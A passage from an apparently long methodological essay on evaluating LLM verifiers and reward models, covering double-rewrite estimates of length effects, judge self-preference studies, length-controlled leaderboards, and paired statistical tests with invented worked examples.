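g(1, z) − g(0, z) + average h after rewriting − h(ξ) of the original

The first two terms are the true effect of length. The last two are the value of the clean-up, and they cancel only if rewriting leaves the average value of h unchanged. The double-rewrite estimate adds the average h after rewriting once and subtracts it once, which leaves only g(1, z) − g(0, z).

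The theorem also requires that scores are bounded and that texts are drawn independently from a population containing both long and short ones. The double-rewrite estimate is then unbiased (right on average), and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary. They wanted to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some circumstances.

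### Tests with a known answer

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, because they knew this should have no effect on a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening of each review, but it also fixed the typos.

Two of their examples show what happens to the estimates:

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
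|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the single-rewrite estimate wrongly includes a two-point penalty from the typos in the effect of the opening vowel. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In the second row, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and kept the "ex-" when it rewrote the review again, so the change appears in both versions that the double-rewrite estimate compares.

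They next tested the effect of length by replacing the reward model with a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive, a task in which length should matter little. They sampled reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated, with the share of positive reviews that were long rising from half to all. They give the sample size as 9,374, although the counts they list after dropping texts too long for the classifier add up to about 9,150.

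The naive estimate rose sharply with the correlation. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, though only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. In this test, the first rewrite therefore removed most of the error for length, and the second made a smaller correction.

### Apparent length bias in reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They concluded that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT had made one of the models by modifying another to try to reduce its bias towards long answers. By the double-rewrite estimate, the modification reduced this bias less than it seemed to.

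In one of eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, GPT-4o corrected the slip "keep them form heating" when it lengthened the answer. The score rose from 0.079 to 0.095, which looks like an effect of length. But when GPT-4o shortened the answer again and kept the correction, the score rose further, to 0.104. Over all eight answers, the estimated effect of length averages 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show that most of an apparent gain from length can come from GPT-4o's clean-up of the text.

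Style can still matter to reward models, as RM-Bench showed, although it varied detail and formatting as well as length.

### Double rewriting in claim verification

To adapt the method to standard negatives, a researcher lengthens each false claim, shortens the result, and compares the verdicts on the two rewritten versions. The rejection rates in this example are invented and stand for a whole set of similar claims:

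| Version | Claim | Words | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patients must have a tumour larger then 5 cm too take part. | 12 | 88% |
| Lengthened | In order to be able to take part in the trial, patients must have a tumour that is larger than 5 cm. | 22 | 90% |
| Lengthened, then shortened | To take part, patients must have a tumour larger than 5 cm. | 12 | 94% |

Comparing the two rewritten versions suggests that extra length lowers the rejection rate by 4 points. The short rewritten version has a rejection rate 6 points higher than the original, which is an estimate of the effect of rewriting itself. The lengthened version combines both effects, so its rate is 2 points higher than the original's and length appears to do no harm. In this case, the clean-up makes errors easier to spot, which hides the harm from the extra words.

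The lengthening test in *When Verification Fails* compares the original claims with only one rewritten version, so the nearly unchanged accuracy that Liu and colleagues reported could mean that neither length nor rewriting had an effect, or that their effects cancelled out. For the chart claims, the rewriting may also have changed the author from an expert to a model. A third version of the same 150 claims, shortened again by the same model, would help distinguish these possibilities.

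Adversarial negatives start out long, so the researcher reverses the procedure. The researcher shortens each claim, lengthens the shortened version and compares the two rewrites. Running both procedures would also show whether length matters more when the violation is hard to find.

### Lengthening adds and shortening deletes

The assumption about direction is doubtful for claims. A model may add a detail when asked to lengthen a claim, or drop one when asked to shorten it. Under the closed-world assumption, either change can alter the correct verdict.

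Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, regardless of their length. A rewriting model lengthens a set of false claims and, in 10% of them, adds an obvious second error that the verifier always catches. The verifier then rejects 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82% of the long versions. Shortening removes the added errors, but suppose it also deletes the original error from another 10% of the claims, making them true. The verifier rejects 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the short versions. These unintended changes alone produce an 8-percentage-point difference that looks like an effect of length.

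Both mistakes bias the estimate in the same direction, so a double-rewrite test could miss a real loss of accuracy caused by length. Adversarial negatives have a different problem because the researcher shortens them first. If shortening removes the violation, the second rewrite is unlikely to restore it, and the comparison then measures how length affects verdicts on true claims.

The sentiment test offers only limited reassurance. It included both lengthening and shortening, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. But a sentiment classifier doesn't check details against evidence, so an invented plot point in a film review would do less harm than an unsupported detail in a claim.

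Better instructions can reduce the imbalance. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of models as judges, used a shortening prompt that let the model remove only redundancy and filler and required it to keep "every fact, number, name and claim". *RewardExplainer* (2026) used separate edits to add or remove a feature. It first had a model find the exact words that expressed the feature, then told the editing model to keep everything else, including errors, as unchanged as possible. For a rephrasing control, that would mean leaving spelling mistakes in place.

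The researcher should still check both rewritten versions for a changed assertion, as the previous section described, and drop the whole set if either fails. Counting the assertions in each version would show whether the long ones contain more. The researcher can partly test the assumption with a third rewrite that lengthens the shortened claim again. If the assumption holds, the new long version should be rejected about as often as the first. A difference would mean that side effects build up from one rewrite to the next. Matching rates would not confirm the assumption, because the model could add the same kind of detail every time it lengthens a claim.

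### Yes-or-no verdicts do not add up

The other assumption, that effects are additive, rarely holds for verdicts. In the threshold model from the earlier discussion of near-perfect scores, suppose that long wording raises a false claim's score by a quarter of a standard deviation, and that the rewriting model's clean-up lowers it by half. These effects simply add up in the score, but not in the share of false claims that the verifier rejects:

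| Spelling and style | Short | Long | Loss from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 77% | 7 points |
| After clean-up | 93% | 89% | 4 points |

Double rewriting would give the 4-point loss, which is a real effect of length on the cleaned-up claims, not on the originals. More generally, if the rewriting model's side effects do not depend on direction, the double-rewrite estimate gives the average effect of length on text that has passed through that model. Additivity is needed only to apply the result to the original text. A failure of the direction assumption is more serious, because the estimate may then not measure an effect of length at all.

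The distinction also affects what a researcher can conclude about the accuracy gap. A result for model-written text may apply fairly well to the adversarial negatives but less well to the chart dataset's standard negatives, which experts wrote.

A researcher with access to the verifier's probability for "supported" can look for additivity on a finer scale. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, are a natural choice because they do not flatten out near 0% and 100%. But they are unbounded and the theorem requires bounded scores, so the researcher would have to cap extreme values. The rejection rates still need reporting, because an average change in log-odds does not translate directly into a number of extra errors.

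### Verifiers and text from their own family

A rewritten claim is also partly the rewriting model's own output. If the verifier is the same model or a closely related one, it may respond differently to that text. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to self-preference in 2024 with experiments on news summaries. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they showed that leading models recognised and favoured their own text, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. Fine-tuning increased both recognition and self-preference.

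A model judging answers may prefer its own because they are better, which is not bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to distinguish this from bias. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was for answers that were in fact better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge picks its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge handled badly.

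Even a judge that picks its own wrong answer may only be confused by a hard question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions a judge had answered wrongly and measured how much probability it gave to its own answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's, and counted only the excess for the judge's own answer as self-preference. For tasks without a known correct answer, they used other models to determine which answer was worse.

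On a set of mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, only 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average appears to include experiments in which the judge favoured the other model's wrong answer, so the control removed more than 100% of the effect. Capping those cases at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, which does not change the conclusion.

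Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 summary experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less probability than they gave other models'. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgement.

### Holding the text fixed and changing the judge

Another way to separate preference from quality is to give the same text to several judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (September 2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. For each answer, they took the average rank the other seven models gave it and subtracted the rank its own author gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain a difference between them.

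All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not know who had written which answer, and telling them who had slightly reduced the effect, so it does not depend on seeing a name.

Ansari and colleagues measured something different from Roytburg and colleagues, which may be why this result seems to conflict with the small effects that remained in the Roytburg study. A judge may rank its own medical answer highly because of the style, or because the same learned medical information, right or wrong, shaped both the answer and the ranking. Ansari and colleagues cannot separate these reasons, and the doctors they recruited had not finished reviewing the answers. Roytburg and colleagues removed part of the effect of shared difficulty by comparing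 a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied model families instead of single models. They had judges from four families compare answers written by each family, but no judge assessed its own output. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of its own family than from judges of other families. Answer length and several measures of quality did not explain the difference.

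The text's familiarity to the judge explained more. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and these probabilities measure how predictable the text is to that model. On average, answers from a judge's own model family had about twice the probability per token of answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

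Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes. Their model, like logistic regression, is nonlinear. In such models, adding a variable that predicts the outcome can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other predictors, a property called non-collapsibility. Familiar text may also be better by the judge's own standards. They suggest varying how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed, which a well-made set of rephrased claims would come close to doing.

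### Self-preference when checking for errors

Ranking answers differs from deciding whether one claim is true. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to claim verification by testing six models on questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, and all six then judged every wrong answer with its source hidden, giving 122,364 verdicts.

All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after a regression controlled for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each author's errors were. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had made it. A verifier that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

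The verifiers also accepted more of their own correct answers, so part of the effect is a shift in threshold. In a follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, acceptance rose by an average of 7.1 points more for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference depends on the scale used. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, it was 10 points, but the corresponding odds ratio was 0.99, which indicates almost no difference. The same verdicts can therefore look like a loss of discrimination when measured in points and a pure threshold shift when measured in odds.

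Similar models may make similar mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing the wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on tasks such as mathematics and logic puzzles, and found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Verifiers from a different model family gave the largest improvements.

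Much of this evidence probably overstates the risk in a rephrasing control. When a model writes a wrong answer, a related verifier may accept it because the verifier would make the same mistake. In a rephrasing control, the error is already in the claim and the rewriting model should change only the wording, so any self-preference should come mainly from style and familiarity. The change-of-writer test in *When Verification Fails* replaced only GPT-5-mini's wording and kept its errors, so it could not detect any effect of shared mistakes.

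Double rewriting should remove some of the effect of authorship from the estimated effect of length, because the same model produces both versions. This assumes that the two effects are additive, for which the evidence is mixed. Ansari and colleagues found that when a model's answer was twice as long, self-preference was 0.54 positions weaker for answers to doctors' questions but 0.24 to 0.33 positions stronger in simulated consultations with patients. Length and authorship can apparently interact, and the direction depends on the task.

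### Several rewriting models and several verifiers

A researcher can measure the effect of authorship by having several models rewrite the same claims and several verifiers judge every version. In this invented example, models from families A, B and C both rewrite and verify the claims. The table shows the share of lengthened false claims that each verifier rejects.

| Verifier | Rewritten by A | Rewritten by B | Rewritten by C | Own family minus average of the others |
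|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 90% | 86% | +3 points |
| B | 90% | 83% | 82% | −3 points |
| C | 86% | 82% | 75% | −9 points |

The numbers in the last column come from a rule that lowers every verifier's rejection rate by exactly 3 points on text from its own family. The rest of the variation arises because A's rewrites make errors easier to spot and C's make them harder to spot. As a result, verifier A appears harder on text from its own family and C appears very lenient with its own, even though the 3-point reduction is the same for both.

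Awuni and colleagues found a severe form of this problem in real data. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, the result mostly reflected which families wrote the best answers (a correlation of 0.95). They solved this by comparing different judges on the same family's text, which works in their design because each judge chooses between two answers and so cannot be more generous overall. Some verifiers are more generous than others, so comparing down a column of the table confuses a verifier's overall strictness with its treatment of its own family. Verifier A still seems 3 points harder on its own family's text, now because it is the strictest verifier.

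With a complete grid, the average is easy to correct. The three same-family cells average 83% and the other six average 86%, which recovers the 3-point effect. Each verifier and each rewriting model has equal weight in both averages, so differences in how strict the verifiers are or how well the models rewrite cancel out. To estimate the effect for each family, a researcher can adapt the regression that Jin and colleagues used, with separate terms for the verifier, the rewriting model and whether the two match. The regression also needs terms for individual claims, because verdicts on the same claim are not independent.

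The researcher can then measure the effect of length within each of the nine cells by comparing a lengthened version of a claim with one that was lengthened and then shortened. If long claims are harder to reject in all nine, no single rewriting model's habits can explain the effect. If the effect appears only where the verifier and the rewriting model belong to the same family, authorship is the more likely cause. If it appears with only one rewriting model, the researcher should look for something that model does when it lengthens a claim.

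With 50 claims, this design produces 300 rewrites and 900 verdicts, or several times as many verdicts if each verifier judges every claim repeatedly. The computing cost is small. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Checking the 300 rewrites by hand for changes in meaning takes far more effort.

Crossing models cannot remove habits they all have, like the shared artefacts in the 2024 study of model-written inference data. Three rewriting models might all correct spelling, prefer the same official phrases and add the same sort of detail. A researcher can guard against this by having people write some of the long versions. If length has the same effect on those claims, the habits of language models are unlikely to explain it.

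## Statistical adjustment for length and the reading of a null result

A researcher who already has verdicts on standard and adversarial negatives can also try to adjust for length statistically, without rewriting any claims.

### Matching and regression

Matching pairs each adversarial negative with a standard negative of about the same length and compares the verdicts within pairs. Stratification is a coarser method that sorts the claims into length bands and compares the two kinds of negative within each band. The table applies stratification to the invented verifier from earlier, which rejects 90% of short false claims and 80% of long ones, however well hidden the error is.

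| Length band | Standard negatives | Rejected | Adversarial negatives | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 160 | 90% | 40 | 90% |
| Long | 40 | 80% | 160 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 88% | 200 | 82% |

The 6-point gap disappears within each band. Stratifying makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because each band has only 40 claims of one type. The 95% margin of error on the gap rises from 7.0 points to 8.7.

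Regression can adjust for several properties at once. For false claims, a suitable model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁V + β₂L + β₃F

where p is the probability that the verifier rejects the claim, V is 1 for an adversarial negative and 0 for a standard one, L is the number of words and F is a formality rating. β₁ estimates the effect of the violation type at equal length and formality. It is in log-odds, so to express it in percentage points the researcher predicts each claim's rejection rate with V set to 0 and then to 1, and averages the difference. A further term, V × L, lets length matter more for one type of violation than the other.

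Regression can use claims that have no close match, but only by assuming how length affects the outcome. In this model every extra word shifts the log-odds by the same amount, whether it is the 11th or the 40th. If length matters only beyond 30 words, β₁ will include part of its effect. β₁ will also include part of the effect of formality if the ratings are poor, and all of the effect of any property the researcher did not measure, such as vagueness. Adjusting for words that state the error itself, by contrast, removes part of what the benchmark is testing.

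### Length control on leaderboards

The best-known adjustments of this kind come from leaderboards that rank chatbots by comparing their answers. AlpacaEval had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the judge tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated how often a model m would beat the baseline b if their answers were equally long. They fitted this regression for each instruction x:

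P(m beats b) = logistic[ θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the two models' general strength, and the last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with Δ set to zero.

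The length correction removed much of the benefit of long answers. When Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the increase was modest (p = 0.07).

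Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which the probability that one model beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, published a version with extra terms for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). The length term is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so it is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

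Arena still publishes style-controlled text scores, and updated them in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections to several leaderboards, including the main text one. One offsets an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other offsets an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

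Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) give the same warning in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* about a later version that controls for how positive an answer sounds. Both posts concern preferences between answers, but the same problem arises when a hidden violation makes a claim both longer and harder to reject.

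### When the hard claims are all longer

Adjustment needs overlap, meaning that both kinds of false claim occur at similar lengths. Suppose every standard negative has about 26 words and every adversarial one about 36, and a verifier rejects 90% of the first group and 78% of the second. At least three explanations fit these results equally well:

| Explanation | Standard, 26 words | Adversarial, 36 words | Standard, 36 words (no data) |
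|---|---|---|---|
| Only the violation matters | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Only length matters | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| Each accounts for half | 90% | 78% | 84% |

The explanations disagree only about the claims in the last column, and the dataset has none of these. Matching on length would find no pairs. A regression would still produce an estimate if lengths varied a little within each group, say from 22 to 30 words and from 32 to 40, but only by extending each group's trend to lengths at which that group has no claims. A rephrasing control supplies the missing claims by lengthening the standard negatives, which is its main advantage over adjustment.

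Dubois and colleagues showed that adjustment can fail badly without overlap. They cut GPT-4 answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar to them in length. Short answers were now always bad, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The length correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A stratified win rate was even easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points, because some strata can contain very few answers.

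Statisticians call the overlap requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length correction needs both long and short answers from every model but does not check for them.

Partial overlap makes an estimate possible but imprecise. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between violation type and length multiplies the standard error of the violation's effect by 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, relative to no correlation. The overlapping claims may also be unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues say only that their adversarial negatives tend to be longer, so some probably match the standard ones in length. Those are likely to include many claims that omit a qualifier and few that add a relation between facts. A length-matched comparison would then estimate the gap for omitted qualifiers better than the gap for the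 whole benchmark.

### Paired verdicts and a difference of zero

A rephrasing control avoids the overlap problem, but its result still needs a margin of error to show how large an effect the test could have missed. For example, the lengthening test in *When Verification Fails* used 50 claims from each dataset and found almost no change in accuracy.

Both versions of a claim have the same violation and evidence, so the verdicts come in pairs. In this invented result, the verifier rejects 45 of 50 false claims in each version:

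| | Long version rejected | Long version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rejected** | 42 | 3 |
| **Original accepted** | 3 | 2 |

Only the six claims with different verdicts carry information about a difference between the versions. If b is the number rejected only in the original version, c the number rejected only in the long version and n the number of claims, then

loss of accuracy = (b − c) / n

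standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The loss here is zero and the standard error is √6/50, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 9.6. If the researcher treated the paired versions as two separate samples of 50 claims, the margin would be 11.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis because questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, which narrows the margin.

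The margin depends on how many verdicts change, even when the accuracies are identical:

| Claims | Changes each way | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±5.5 points |
| 50 | 3 | ±9.6 points |
| 50 | 5 | ±12.4 points |
| 150 | 9 | ±5.5 points |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed in each direction, so readers cannot calculate the margin for their test. Three changes each way, or 12% of claims, is plausible because academic rewording changed about a tenth of one model's verdicts in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

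If no verdict changes, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong for 50 claims. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also gives zero because every resample contains no changes. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If rewording changed the verdict on a share q of all such claims, the chance of seeing no changes among 50 would be (1 − q)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is 5.8%, so rewording could still affect about 6% of claims. With no changes among 150 claims, the limit is 2%.

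Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe the same failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, for a single accuracy score when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using the normal distribution for averages of large samples. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. For a single score, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account.

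### Comparing the margin with the published gaps

If three verdicts changed each way among the 50 claims, the lengthening test could not rule out a wording effect of up to 9.6 points. Of the 24 accuracy gaps that Liu and colleagues report, 13 are smaller than that, so wording could account for all of any one of them. It could also account for up to three-quarters of Gemini 3.0 Flash's 12.7-point gap on the clinical-trial claims and up to just over a third of its 26.7-point gap on the chart claims.

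Pooling the 150 claims narrows the margin to 5.5 points, but the pooled result should be compared with a model's average gap across the datasets. Those averages range from 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 18.1 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, and six of the eight exceed 5.5. If the result for standard negatives also holds for adversarial ones, a pooled difference of zero would be fairly good evidence that wording does not explain the whole average gap for most of the models. A zero could still hide a large effect in one dataset and an opposite effect in another.

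The gaps are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues write that the gaps exceed a sampling uncertainty of "±3% at n=200". The standard error of an accuracy score is √[p(1 − p)/n], which for 200 claims is 2.1 points at 90% accuracy, 2.8 at 80% and 3.1 at 75%. Their figure is therefore about one standard error, and the 95% margin is roughly twice as large. Even the 3-point figure is larger than the 2.0-point gap and equal to two others.

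Each gap also carries the sampling error of both scores it compares. On the table claims, GPT-5.4 rejected 93.0% of the standard negatives and 91.0% of the adversarial ones, a gap of 2.0 points with a 95% margin of error of 5.3 points. Gemini's 26.7-point gap has a margin of 8.2, so sampling error cannot account for it. With 200 claims in each group, eight of the 24 gaps are smaller than their margins and two others barely exceed them. All 24 gaps point in the same direction, which still makes an overall gap likely, but this is weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would provide because the models judged the same claims.

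Subtracting a wording effect from a gap combines the uncertainty in both. Gemini's 12.7-point gap has a margin of error of 7.7 points, and the hypothetical wording effect of zero has a margin of 9.6. If the errors are independent, the gap after adjusting for wording is 12.7 points with a margin of 12.3, so it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points.

### McNemar's test and a 12-point change

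McNemar's test checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. If wording has no effect, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, sets out the exact form of the test, which compares b with the number of heads expected in b + c tosses. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for larger samples:

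χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The exact version is preferable when few verdicts change. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, switches to the approximation only when about 25 or more verdicts change.

The largest change in the change-of-writer test was GPT-5-mini's 12-point gain on the chart claims, a net change of six verdicts. Whether it is distinguishable from chance depends on the unreported total number of changes:

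| Verdicts corrected | Verdicts lost | Exact p-value | 95% interval for the gain (normal formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.0 to 21.0 points |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.4 to 22.6 points |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.1 to 23.9 points |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 | −1.2 to 25.2 points |

One verdict in the opposite direction raises the p-value above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the second and third rows, the interval excludes zero even though the difference is not significant under the exact test. This illustrates the warning by Bowyer and colleagues about using normal-approximation formulas on small samples.

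The 12-point change is also the largest of six results, from two verifiers on three datasets. A simple correction for six comparisons divides the 0.05 threshold by six, giving 0.008, and even six changes in one direction and none in the other would not meet it. For larger studies, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a single regression that handles any number of models judging the same questions, and also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

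The result is too weak to establish that Gemini's wording made the errors easier to spot. It is equally weak evidence that wording has no effect on adversarial negatives, because most of these rows are also compatible with a gain of 20 points.

### Equivalence testing

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that wording has no important effect, just as it does not show that two sets of claims match in length. A researcher who wants to show that wording has no important effect needs an equivalence test, with a margin δ (the smallest change in accuracy that would matter) fixed before collecting verdicts. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that accuracy falls by δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it rises by δ or more. The versions count as equivalent if both tests reject at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in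 accuracy lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

The margin should depend on the gap under study. If the aim is to show that wording explains less than a quarter of Gemini's 12.7-point gap, the margin has to be about 3 points. A 10-point margin would be far too wide, because an effect that explained most of the gap could then count as negligible.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two models:

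n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm (α) and of a missed difference (β). The terms in the second bracket sum to the variance of the difference on one question. In that sum, ω² is the part due to real differences between questions. The σ² terms are the part due to random variation in each model's answers, which shrinks as the number of answers per question (K) grows.

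The same formula works for two versions of a claim judged by one verifier. With one verdict per version and no average difference, the variance is simply the share of verdicts that change. An equivalence test uses different z values. A 5% level for each one-sided test gives 1.645. For 80% power (an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero), the remaining 20% risk is split between the two tests, which gives 1.282. With 12% of verdicts changing and a 3-point margin,

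n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 1,140 claims

The table gives the requirement for other margins, to the nearest ten claims:

| Margin | 12% of verdicts change | 6% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 50 |
| 5 points | 410 | 210 |
| 3 points | 1,140 | 570 |
| 2 points | 2,570 | 1,280 |

With 150 claims and nine changes in each direction, the observed difference is zero and the 90% interval is ±4.7 points. This result would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin but fail one with a 3-point margin. Rewriting all of the roughly 600 standard negatives that Liu and colleagues sampled would give only about a 37% chance of passing at 3 points.

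A researcher who cares only about whether longer wording lowers accuracy can run one of the two tests, the non-inferiority test. This reduces the number of claims needed at a 3-point margin to about 820. The researcher has to make this choice before seeing the results, because a rise in accuracy can also be informative, for instance if the rewriting model has added a second error.

### Judging each version more than once

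Judging each version several times and averaging the verdicts reduces the variance that comes from randomness rather than wording. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.6.

For a rephrasing control, suppose the variance of 0.12 consists of 0.08 from random variation and 0.04 from real differences in how individual claims respond to rewording. Averaging five verdicts per version reduces the variance to 0.04 + 0.08/5 = 0.056. The 95% margin for 50 claims falls from 9.6 points to 6.6, and an equivalence test at 3 points needs about 530 claims instead of 1,140. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave a variance of 0.04 and a requirement of about 380 claims. McNemar's test needs a single yes-or-no verdict per version, so the researcher would analyse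 the averaged scores with a paired t-test or a paired confidence interval instead.

Setting the temperature to zero also removes most random variation, but Miller advises against it as a way to gain precision. It tends to turn a 55% chance of rejection into certain rejection and a 45% chance into certain acceptance. In his example, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the minimum variance in the scores, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average, so a small difference between two groups of claims can look very large. This may have contributed to the smallest Qwen3 model's 59.5-point gap. When a verifier answers without written reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability it assigns to each verdict, which removes the random variation without changing the temperature.

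### Claims from the same document

The calculations so far treat every claim as independent. Several claims about one trial report are not, since a confusing report can affect the verdicts on all of them. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per document and ρ is the correlation between results for claims from the same document. For a rephrasing control, ρ applies to the change in verdict, which may be less correlated than the verdicts themselves. If 150 claims come from 50 documents and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.4. The claims then provide as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the 5.5-point margin grows to 6.6. The equivalence test at 3 points would need about 1,600 claims instead of 1,140.

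The correction can be much larger. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems in different ways. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates, in which case ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clustering mattered much less for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

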